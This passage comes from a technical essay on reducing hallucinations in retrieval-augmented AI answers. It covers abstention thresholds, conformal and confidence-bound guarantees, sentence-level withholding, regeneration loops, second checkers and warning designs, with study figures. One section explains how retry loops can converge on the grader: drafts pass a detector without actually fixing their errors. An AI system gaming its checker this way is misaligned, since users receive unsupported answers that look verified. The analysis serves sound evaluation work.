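- with the trained selector, 309 answers shown, about 264 right and 45 wrong.

A better selector thus gave users over 100 more right answers without increasing the number of wrong ones. These figures are averages over two levels of caution, and an answer counts as right only if it matches the answer key.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

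A system that withholds answers after generating them needs a threshold, and the operator has to choose it using answers that weren't used to train the detector. The archive could collect 500 real questions and have the finished system answer them, with the same model, prompt and retrieval that visitors will use. Someone would label each answer as supported or unsupported, and the detector would score it. For each candidate threshold, the archive would then count how many answers the system would show and how many of those are unsupported.

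Suppose 50 of the 500 answers are unsupported and the counts are these:

| Threshold | Answers shown | Unsupported among them | Unsupported rate | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 252 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 156 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 450 | 25 | 5.6% | 25 |
| None | 500 | 50 | 10.0% | 0 |

If the archive wants at most 5% of its answers to be unsupported, the obvious choice is 0.6, the most permissive threshold that meets the limit.

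Researchers often pick a threshold by a different rule, which can work badly for an operator. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe HALO, a system from the software vendor FlowX.AI that combines several safeguards. They tested a simplified public version of one part, which searches the source for each value in an answer and checks whether the sums add up. They chose the threshold that maximized F1, which balances the share of unsupported answers caught against the share of flags that are correct.

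On 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, the detector at that threshold caught 84% of the unsupported answers, but only 41.5% of its flags were right. A system that withheld every flagged answer would show about 29% of the answers and lose almost two thirds of the good ones. About 19% of the answers shown would still be unsupported, compared with 34.9% without a detector.

Răduță and colleagues also report results at fixed levels of coverage. Withholding the most suspect fifth of the answers raises the supported share from 65.1% to 67.4%, and withholding half raises it to 76.0%. For 1,000 answers, withholding half removes about 229 unsupported answers and 271 supported ones. Choosing that half at random would remove about 175 unsupported answers and 325 supported ones, so the detector removes only about 54 more unsupported answers than chance.

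Those figures are for simple matching rules alone, while the commercial product also uses a language model as a judge. On the same answers, a judge model achieved an AUROC of about 0.85, against 0.64 for the rules. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen unsupported answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one. Withholding answers by the judge's score should therefore lose far fewer good ones, though Răduță and colleagues don't report the curve that would show this.

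### From a measured rate to a guarantee

The 3.5% in the archive's table comes from 400 labelled answers, and another 400 might give 5% or more. Choosing the threshold that looks best also introduces bias, because a threshold can look good by luck. Several methods add a safety margin to allow for this.

An early one for language models comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Take $n$ labelled questions, called the calibration set, and let $E(t)$ be the number that the system would answer badly at threshold $t$. The rule is to use the most permissive threshold that satisfies

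$$\frac{E(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the error limit. The added 1 stands for the next live question. Nobody knows yet how it will turn out, so the rule assumes the worst. If it comes from the same source as the other $n$ questions, it is no likelier to turn out badly than any of them, so its chance of a bad answer is at most $\alpha$. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new one could equally well have arrived in any order.

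With a 5% limit, the archive can use 0.6, since 15/501 is 3.0%. The 0.8 threshold just fails, at 26/501, or 5.2%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit bad answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so many of the answers it does give can still be wrong. For example, a system that answered one question in ten and got half of those answers wrong would meet a 5% limit. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from a particular set can allow more bad answers than the limit.

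Their method relies on the fact that withholding one more answer can never increase the number of bad answers shown. But withholding a good answer raises the unsupported rate, so limiting that rate requires a different method.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, calculate an upper confidence bound for each threshold, which is a cautious estimate of how high the true error rate among shown answers could be. They then choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit:

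$$\hat t = \max\{\,t : B(t;\,\delta/K) \le \alpha\,\}$$

$K$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Each bound $B$ has at most a $\delta/K$ chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the $K$ bounds is too low is at most $\delta$.

There are two versions of the bound. If $m$ of the calibration answers pass the threshold and $k$ of those are bad, the Hoeffding bound is

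$$B = \frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest true error rate at which the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer bad answers among $m$ is at least $\delta/K$. It has no such simple formula, but it is exact and usually tighter when errors are rare. *COIN* (2025), an earlier method, had already used it to select a threshold, likewise picking the largest one whose bound stays within the limit.

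Here are both bounds for the archive, with five thresholds and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Threshold | Measured rate | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 4.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| 0.6 | 3.5% | 6.3% | 11.1% |
| 0.8 | 5.6% | 8.6% | 12.7% |
| None | 10.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% |

With the Clopper–Pearson bound, the archive has to lower its threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, which withholds another 92 good answers to remove 8 unsupported ones. With the Hoeffding bound, no threshold qualifies, and the method reports that the limit is unattainable. With ten times as many labelled answers and the same measured rates, the Clopper–Pearson bound at 0.6 would be about 4.2%, and the archive could keep that threshold.

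The resulting guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95%, the calibration set yields either no threshold or one at which at most 5% of shown answers are unsupported in the long run. It doesn't give the probability that any particular answer is unsupported, and it covers only what the labels measure. In one test, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if a program rated it similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee there applies to the program's ratings.

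Dong and Shinnou tested seven models, dividing the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are the results for three of the models on TriviaQA, with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage, 10% limit | Coverage, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 93.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 51.7% | 23.8% |

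For the smallest model, 34 of the 100 divisions gave no usable threshold at the 5% limit, and the 23.8% is an average over the other 66. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no usable threshold in any division.

Qwen2.5-14B makes fewer errors than Llama-3.1-8B, but it can answer fewer questions at the 5% limit. Its uncertainty scores are evidently worse at separating its errors from its right answers.

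The table also shows that a tighter limit removes more right answers for each wrong one, as Chow predicted for character readers. For every 1,000 questions, the 10% limit removes about 32 of Llama's right answers and 31 wrong ones. Tightening the limit to 5% removes another 167 right answers and 54 wrong ones.

The error rates on the test halves mostly stayed within the limits. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because Dong and Shinnou used $\delta$ for each threshold instead of $\delta/K$. They justify this with a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order. That procedure normally stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm goes on to test the whole list.

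### When live questions differ from the calibration set

Suppose 80% of the archive's answers concern opening hours, of which 2% are unsupported, and 20% concern family history, of which 12% are unsupported. The overall rate is 4%, so a 5% guarantee holds, but people researching their families get unsupported answers at more than twice the promised rate. If a television program about genealogy then raises the family history share to half, the overall rate rises to 7% and the guarantee fails, although neither the model nor the detector has changed.

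Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard school science questions, with an error limit of 10%, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Qwen3-4B's average error rate rose to 9.9%, so close to the limit that nearly half of the trials exceeded it. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the average was 3.4% and none of the 500 trials exceeded the limit.

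They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, which might have biased the result. When they defined it by another model's score instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

Changing the prompt can raise the error rate as much as changing the questions. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with one prompt, then switched to one that asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold for the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

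A threshold can fail in the same way when the subject changes. Terven and colleagues took the selector that did so well on TriviaQA and applied it, without recalibration, to questions that people had typed into Google. Its total score, which subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer, was below zero, worse than if it had abstained on every question.

Separate thresholds protect small groups, but someone has to label enough answers from each group. Even if the labelled answers contained no errors, the archive would need 59 of them to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%. If it had five groups and wanted that confidence for all of them at once, it would need 90 from each.

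Salem and colleagues relax this requirement by arranging groups in a tree, for example with all questions at the top, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. The system tries the threshold for the narrowest group first. If the answer fails there, or the group is too small to have a threshold, it tries the next group up. The questions that reach a broader group tend to be harder than average, so each broader threshold is set using only the calibration questions that went unanswered in the narrower groups.

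The method makes models answer far fewer questions. On the science questions, without any shift, it lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage from 84.9% to 47.8%. Compared with a single threshold, it avoided about 51 wrong answers per 1,000 questions but lost about 320 right ones. Llama-3.1-8B's coverage fell from 69.5% to 47.5%. On a harder test with 57 academic subjects, meeting the guarantee left coverage below 2%.

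### Withholding single sentences

Most of these losses occur because the system withholds a whole answer over one bad claim. It can instead score each sentence or claim separately and remove only those that score above the threshold. The archive's visitor would then lose only the sentence "Entry is free."

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, tried this on summaries of doctor-patient conversations and radiology reports. Their score uses attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each part of the input as it writes each token. For every token, they add up the weights on each source sentence and keep the largest total. A summary sentence's score is the average of these totals over its tokens. A low score means that the model's attention was spread thinly, which may indicate that no particular part of the source supports the sentence.

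The summaries came from HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with medical training, and Qwen3-8B, a general one. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the source supported each sentence, and a partly supported sentence counted as a failure. For HuatuoGPT, the share of supported sentences was 61.7% with nothing withheld, 72.6% after withholding the lowest-scoring 20%, 76.8% after 40% and 80.4% after 60%. The same figures look different as counts per 1,000 sentences:

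| Sentences withheld | Unsupported removed | Supported removed |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 164 | 36 |
| Next 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Next 200 | 61 | 139 |

Among the first 200 sentences the system removes, more than four are unsupported for each supported one. After that, it removes more supported sentences than unsupported ones. Even after it has withheld 60% of the text, about one in five of the remaining sentences is unsupported.

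The method hardly worked for Qwen3-8B. The share of its sentences that were supported rose only from 62.2% to about 65%, and it fell below 62.2% when the system kept less than a fifth of the sentences. Yan and colleagues suspect that medical training gave HuatuoGPT more focused attention. With only two models, that remains a guess, but operators can't assume a score that works for one model will work for another.

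If 61.7% of sentences are supported and errors are independent, only about 23% of three-sentence summaries contain no unsupported sentence, so withholding whole summaries would have meant withholding most of them. Removing only the unsupported sentences keeps the supported parts of the other 77%.

A guarantee is harder to give for sentences than for answers. The confidence bounds assume that labelled items are drawn independently, but sentences in the same summary tend to share errors, for example when the model misreads the source at the start and builds on the mistake. An operator can avoid this problem by drawing one sentence at random from each answer for the calibration set, but then only that sentence is labelled.

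Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of what remains. If the archive's answer read "The reading room is open Tuesday to Friday. It closes on public holidays," and the detector wrongly removed the second sentence, the visitor would get a misleading answer, even though all the remaining text was supported. In a medical summary, the missing sentence might mention an allergy. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest keeping suspect sentences visible and marking them with a colored background or an icon, so that a clinician can check them.

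## Does regenerating a suspect answer fix it?

Regenerating a suspect answer often fixes it, but can also spoil an answer that was fine. In the experiments below, a second attempt repaired between about an eighth and two thirds of the bad items that a detector had flagged, and damaged up to a fifth of the good ones it had flagged by mistake. The system usually relies on the same detector to decide whether the new answer is good enough, so any errors that still reach users are ones the detector missed.

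### Five ways to try again

The survey *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026) divides these methods into those that correct a single answer and those that generate several and rank them. Suppose the detector has flagged "Entry is free" in the archive's answer about the reading room.

The simplest method is to give the model the same question and pages again. The new draft may leave out the fee by chance, but it may also repeat it, because the input hasn't changed. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), which compares ways of correcting reasoning errors, naive retrying lowered accuracy after the first round.

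The system can instead show the model its old answer with the detector's feedback, such as "No source found for 'Entry is free.'" This should help if the feedback is right. The prompt in *CyberCorrect* names the type of error to fix, and accuracy fell by 5.6 points when a generic prompt replaced it. But in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the share of errors GPT-3.5 fixed fell from 26.8% to 15.5% when the prompt included the error location given by the model's own check. That location may have been wrong. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may do better.

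A third method edits only the flagged words, leaving the sentences about opening hours and booking unchanged. In *OSCAR* (2026), regenerating only the uncertain stretches removed 41% of the unsupported text from a set of RAGTruth answers. But other sentences may depend on the flagged one. If the answer went on to say "so you won't need any cash", an editor that deleted only "Entry is free" would leave that claim in place.

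*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested how much an early error affects the text that follows. When the researchers replaced a wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so most of the benefit seems to come from regenerating the rest of the answer.

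The system can also search for new evidence before rewriting, for example with the query "reading room entry fee". This is the only method here that can find a fact missing from the original pages, but it costs more. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a system for investigating computer failures that chooses between the two kinds of repair. If a report's support score is between 0.65 and 0.80, the system rewrites it from the same evidence, which takes one extra model call. Below 0.65, it gathers new evidence, which typically costs ten to a hundred times as much.

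Finally, the system can write several drafts and keep the one with the best score. How well this works depends on how well the score identifies right answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers gave the right answer to 86–93% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% when language models judged the drafts. On graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than consulting a single judge once.

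Support scores are also biased. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier findings that they favor text copied from the source, and that scores which only penalize errors favor short answers. For the archive, a draft that copied the opening hours but left out the booking rule might well score highest.

### When the evidence holds no answer

Now suppose a visitor asks only about the entry fee, and the archive's pages don't mention it. The right reply is "I found no information on entry fees," but most of these methods reach it only by luck:

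- Sampling again produces another invention unless the model happens to decline.
- A complaint may make the model decline, or it may produce a vaguer invention such as "Entry is usually free."
- Editing the flagged words leaves nothing, because the whole answer was one unsupported claim.
- A new search helps if the archive has a page about fees somewhere.
- Picking the best of several drafts gives the least suspicious invention, unless one of the drafts declines.

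Some checks catch only claims that the sources contradict, so unsupported claims can pass. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system that rewrites a claim only if a retrieved passage contradicts it. It lets through claims that the passages neither support nor contradict, so it would leave "Entry is free" unchanged. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a faithfulness score based only on contradictions averaged 0.978 out of 1 when the system retrieved no documents.

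A system that keeps regenerating flagged answers will eventually get an invented one past even a stricter check. Say 100 visitors ask about things the pages don't cover, the model invents an answer every time, and the detector catches each invention with 80% probability. After one draft each, 20 inventions get through. After three drafts the total is 49, and after ten it is 89. Real drafts of the same answer resemble each other, so the detector would often flag the new draft too, and the total would grow more slowly. The system would then spend most of its retries on questions it can't answer.

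A loop therefore needs a limit, and three attempts is common. In a pilot test on questions about images, *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that accuracy stopped improving after three retries, while the average wait kept growing in proportion to the number of retries allowed.

The loop also needs a fallback for when every attempt fails. *LATTS* (2025), a method for checking reasoning step by step, can either stop with "I don't know" or continue with the rejected step that scored highest. Continuing seems a poor choice for the archive, since it would give visitors text that had failed every check. Kamelhar's system returns the report flagged as degraded.

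*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-written code for software packages that don't exist. Code from Llama-3.1-8B failed the check on 114 of 300 requests, and retrying fixed 28 of them. A second model then tried 85 of the remaining 86 and fixed 14. The other 72 requests, nearly a quarter of the 300, ended with a warning not to install the packages.

### A rewriting service in production

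Microsoft built detection and rewriting into some of its products. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the service in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, an industry-track paper at the language technology conference NAACL.

Wang and colleagues' service uses three small models to compare each output with its source. One looks for names, dates and similar items that the source lacks, another judges whether the source implies the text, and the third marks unsupported words. A set of decision trees combines their results into one score. If the score is too high, GPT-4 rewrites the text using the detectors' findings, and the detectors check the new version. The service blocks text that still fails. The researchers avoided using GPT-4 as the detector because it took 7.9 seconds per check, while their own models took just over one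 second.

Wang and colleagues tried two instructions for the rewriter, GPT-4. When it reasoned at length and rewrote the whole text, it fixed 66.0% of the hallucinations and produced 587 tokens on average. When it rewrote only the suspect sentences, it fixed 44.7% and produced 130 tokens. GPT-4 also judged whether the hallucinations were fixed. For production, they chose to rewrite only the suspect sentences, accepting fewer fixes in exchange for a shorter wait.

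A person then checked the service on 630 bullet points from summaries. The detectors had flagged 25 of them, 15 correctly, and rewriting had repaired 10 of those 15. These numbers are small, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many unsupported points the detectors missed or what rewriting did to the 10 false alarms.

In a month of live traffic, the service blocked 3.2% of outputs without rewriting and 0.58% with it. Rewriting let users see about 262 more of every 10,000 outputs. This gain in coverage doesn't show that the unsupported rate fell, because errors that the detectors miss don't count as blocked.

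About 82% of the flagged outputs passed the detectors after rewriting, but the human reviewer judged only two thirds of the real errors fixed. GPT-4's estimate on live traffic was "above 50%". These figures aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and some flagged outputs were fine from the start. But we would expect a gap like this if some rewrites passed the detectors without fixing the error.

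Only about 3% of outputs went to the rewriter, so rewriting didn't change the wait for most users. The checks took 1.2 seconds at the median and 2.0 seconds at the 95th percentile, with or without rewriting. At the 98th percentile, rewriting raised the time from 2.4 to 7.1 seconds.

### What correction repairs and what it breaks

Masimov and colleagues give the most detailed count of both. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the contradicted claims, for up to three rounds. The study ran four versions of the search three times each, which produced 1,920 final answers.

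The researchers audited all 606 claims that the checker flagged in its first pass, and only 284 (47%) were real errors. Many flags concerned the same claim, so they also followed each distinct claim to the end:

| What happened to the claim | Real errors (59) | Correct claims flagged by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Survived in a weaker form | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
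| Stayed as it was, remained flagged, or varied between runs | 9 | 25 |

Correction fixed 64% of the real errors and turned 20% of the wrongly flagged claims into errors. It had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers. The rewriter is unlikely to do well when a flag is wrong, because it has been told to fix a correct claim. It can pass the check by weakening the claim until nothing contradicts it, which is safe but makes the claim less useful to a doctor.

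*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repairs on 916 flagged answers from RAGTruth: deleting each unsupported claim, replacing it with text from the source, or having a model rewrite it. If a rewrite failed a second check, the system tried source text and then deletion. For the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison," the source supported only the possible 15-year prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it gave "She could face 15 years in prison."

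Three language models judged the results. The last three columns give the share of answers in which each judge found unsupported content:

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Delete | 64% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Replace with source text | 75% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewrite | 80% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion doing best on support but keeping the least text. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Rewriting lowered the rate by 28 percentage points according to Qwen but by less than 2 according to Gemma, which flagged nearly everything. Even the rewriting system deleted more than half of the 3,014 claims it tried to repair, because it couldn't produce a version that passed.

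RAGTruth's annotators had marked 176 of the 916 answers as free of unsupported content, and the system edited 83.5% of those. Some of these edits may have been justified, since a re-annotation described in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) found unsupported text in 676 answers the original annotators had passed. Mulakkayala and colleagues can't tell how many of the edits did harm, and they didn't test whether the repaired answers were still useful.

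Other experiments found less damage. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), generating a new answer using stored guidance turned 38.6% of wrong answers into right ones and 4.5% of right answers into wrong ones. Repeatedly revising the old answer corrected about 9% of wrong answers and made 14% of right answers wrong. These percentages include answers the checker never flagged, so the damage among flagged answers alone was probably higher.

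In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a follow-up prompt corrected only 11.8% of 178 arithmetic errors flagged by a probe. The probe also flagged 22 correct steps by mistake, and all of them stayed correct after the prompt. Rechecking a sum is easier than deciding whether a guideline supports a sentence, so I wouldn't expect correct answers in the archive to be made wrong so rarely.

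### Time and money

The Microsoft service is fast because its detectors are small and it rewrites little. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FastDC*, timed a more demanding process. Their system generates ten extra answers to measure agreement. If the original answer looks doubtful, the system searches for evidence and goes through it item by item, revising the answer where necessary. They ran Qwen2.5-14B on a single graphics processor with 32 questions in progress at once, so the times include queueing.

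| | One-sentence answers | Paragraph answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent for correction | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| Mean time | 11.4 s | 46.6 s |
| 95th percentile | 53.9 s | 100.8 s |
| Mean time after optimization | 7.5 s | 38.0 s |
| 95th percentile after optimization | 28.9 s | 72.5 s |

The optimized version shares computation between similar drafts and reuses text that the correction leaves unchanged. It still takes more than half a minute on average to produce a paragraph, which is long for someone waiting at a website but might be acceptable for a report. Money may matter less, since a full run in the cardiology experiment cost about 1.7 cents per question, including up to three rounds of correction.

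### The archive's 170 flagged drafts

The archive's detector flagged 170 of 1,000 drafts, 80 of them unsupported and 90 supported. Suppose the system regenerates all 170, and half of the unsupported drafts and 90% of the supported ones come back supported. These rates are assumptions, but they are similar to the experimental results. The new drafts would be 121 supported answers (40 + 81) and 49 unsupported ones (40 + 9).

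The same detector now checks the regenerated drafts. If it performs as before, it passes 90% of the supported drafts (about 109) and 20% of the unsupported ones (about 10). The system adds these 119 answers to the 830 that the detector never flagged and withholds the other 51.

| | Withhold all flagged drafts | Rewrite, detector performs as before | Rewrite, detector misses half of bad second drafts |
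|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 830 | 949 | 963 |
| Unsupported among them | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Coverage | 83% | 95% | 96% |
| Unsupported rate | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.6% |

Rewriting gives visitors 109 more good answers than withholding does, and 10 more unsupported ones. That may be worthwhile, but rewriting has not made the answers safer on average. If the rates stayed the same, a third attempt at the remaining 51 drafts would raise coverage to 98% and the unsupported rate to 3.5%.

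In the last column, 18% of the rewritten answers that visitors see are unsupported, nearly twice the 10% rate among the archive's original, unchecked drafts.

### Why retrying favors errors that the detector can't see

A detector might miss more errors in second drafts because the system keeps only the ones that pass. A draft can pass because it is supported or because it contains a type of error the detector misses, and retrying gives both kinds of draft more chances to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that a retry loop can "converge on the grader rather than on the task".

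Iyengar gives a formula for this, building on an argument from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Let $q$ be the chance that a draft is supported. As before, $d$ is the share of unsupported drafts that the detector catches and $f$ the share of supported drafts that it wrongly flags. If the system writes up to $N$ independent drafts and shows the first one that passes, the chance that the visitor gets a supported answer is

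$$S_N = \frac{(1-f)\,q}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad s = (1-f)\,q + (1-d)(1-q)$$

where $s$ is the chance that a draft passes. As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the result approaches the fraction in front, which is the share of passing drafts that are supported. More attempts can't raise it above that. With the archive's detector ($d = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$) and a question that the model gets right half the time, the ceiling is 82%.

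For a single question, retrying doesn't change the share of shown answers that are unsupported. It does change the mix of questions that get answers, because hard questions fail more often and so get more retries. Suppose half the questions are easy ($q = 0.9$) and half are hard ($q = 0.1$):

| Drafts allowed | Coverage | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 18% |
| 3 | 80% | 27% |
| No limit | 100% | 35% |

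The detector is equally good in all three rows. The unsupported rate nearly doubles only because the detector eventually accepts an answer to more of the hard questions.

The cardiology experiment shows how many errors a checker can miss. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but they counted only errors that the checker still flagged. A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From that sample, they estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 (range 95 to 963), which is more than the 284 real errors the checker had flagged at the start. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that correction removed a much smaller share of the errors than the 1.7% implies.

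There is also some indirect evidence that rewriting makes errors harder to find. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in financial research notes and passed the notes through three more AI agents, which analyzed, rewrote and edited them. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, found 72.0% of the planted errors in the original notes and 50.9% in the final text. The evidence is indirect because those agents weren't trying to satisfy a detector, and because the archive's detector can consult the source.

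The choice of rewriter may matter too. In Iyengar's data on programming tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed a fixed set of tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. An archive that rewrites with a stronger model should therefore label a sample of second drafts separately. Iyengar found that, for checkers that give a score, resetting the threshold for each model removed this difference.

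### Adding a second checker

The usual response is to have a different program check the rewritten answers, so that an error remains only if both programs miss it. This works to the extent that the two programs miss different errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether different models make the same mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between different kinds of judge from different companies. These findings are compatible, because an overlap of 16% can be small and still be more than chance. If two checkers were each wrong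 on 15% of items at random, their errors would overlap by about 8%.

In Iyengar's data, the benefit depends on the task. On the mathematics problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed the share of right answers by at most 0.3 points. On the science questions, the same change added between 1.2 and 4.8 points.

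Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

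Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck their first checker's decisions, which is closer to the archive's situation. The doctor found five wrong claims among those the first checker had accepted, and GPT-5.4 rejected three of them and called one unverifiable. It helped less with false alarms, rejecting 113 of the 235 claims that the first checker had wrongly rejected. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so it was not fully independent.

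Suppose the archive's original detector misses half of the bad second drafts, so that about 25 bad and 109 good ones pass. An independent checker that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones would leave 5 bad and 98 good. The unsupported rate would fall from 4.6% to 2.7%, and coverage would be 93%. If the checker missed many of the same errors as the detector and caught only 40% of the bad drafts, the rate would be 3.7%.

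Neither result gets below the 2.4% that the archive would achieve by withholding every flagged draft, because 20 unsupported first drafts were never flagged and so never reached the second checker. The archive could also run the second checker on all the unflagged drafts. At the 80% catch rate, it would find 16 of the 20 unsupported drafts but also flag about 81 of the 810 good ones.

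## Do warnings change what people do with a suspect answer?

Warnings can stop people from accepting bad answers, depending on what the warnings mark. General disclaimers have had weak or mixed effects. Highlights and hedged wording have helped when they marked the right claims and readers could check them. Hedges placed by a poor detector made people less likely to accept good answers, and even with perfectly placed hedges, people accepted about a third of the marked errors.

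Besides the general disclaimer and the highlighted sentence shown earlier, the archive could attach a warning or a confidence score to a whole answer, or have the model hedge in its own words, as in "I'm not sure, but entry may be free."

### General disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, students read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other one was correct, and could then switch. They switched 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

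The paper's title overstates its results. The odds ratio for switching with a disclaimer, compared with no disclaimer, was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). If 15.3% of people switch without a disclaimer, that interval means between about 8% and 32% would switch with one, so the disclaimer could have halved the advice's influence or doubled it.

These students also gave the advice little weight to begin with, so the warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. Because Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether a disclaimer helps people reject wrong advice.

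*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) did use both right and wrong advice, and its results were more favorable to disclaimers. The 400 online participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw a permanent disclaimer that they should verify the advice. Others saw highlights on words for which the model's confidence was low, or advice that contained hints but not the answer itself.

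All three aids tended to make people reject advice more often, including good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people both follow good advice and reject bad advice, known as appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Perhaps this is because readers can check an argument against the question but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. Each task had only two questions, so it's hard to be sure.

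A review of 18 studies by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, finds that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the AI's specific false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and improved error detection in three domains. For the archive, that would mean replacing "AI answers can contain mistakes" with something like "This assistant sometimes invents fees that our pages don't list."

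Blanchard and colleagues also note that nearly every study measures whether people relied on the answer, but few measure whether they doubted it or tried to check it. So when a disclaimer fails, we usually can't tell whether people overlooked it, saw it but didn't check the answer, or checked and missed the error.

### Highlighting the doubtful passage

Kamei and colleagues had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents, using an AI answer and a button that opened the documents. Over 960 trials of three questions each, people got 78.1% of the questions right with no highlights and 84.4% with suspect sentences highlighted in a single color. Accuracy was 87.5% with separate colors for contradictions and additions, and 86.9% when each flag also had a written reason. Comparing each version with the one before it gave clear evidence of a benefit only for adding the single-color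 highlights.

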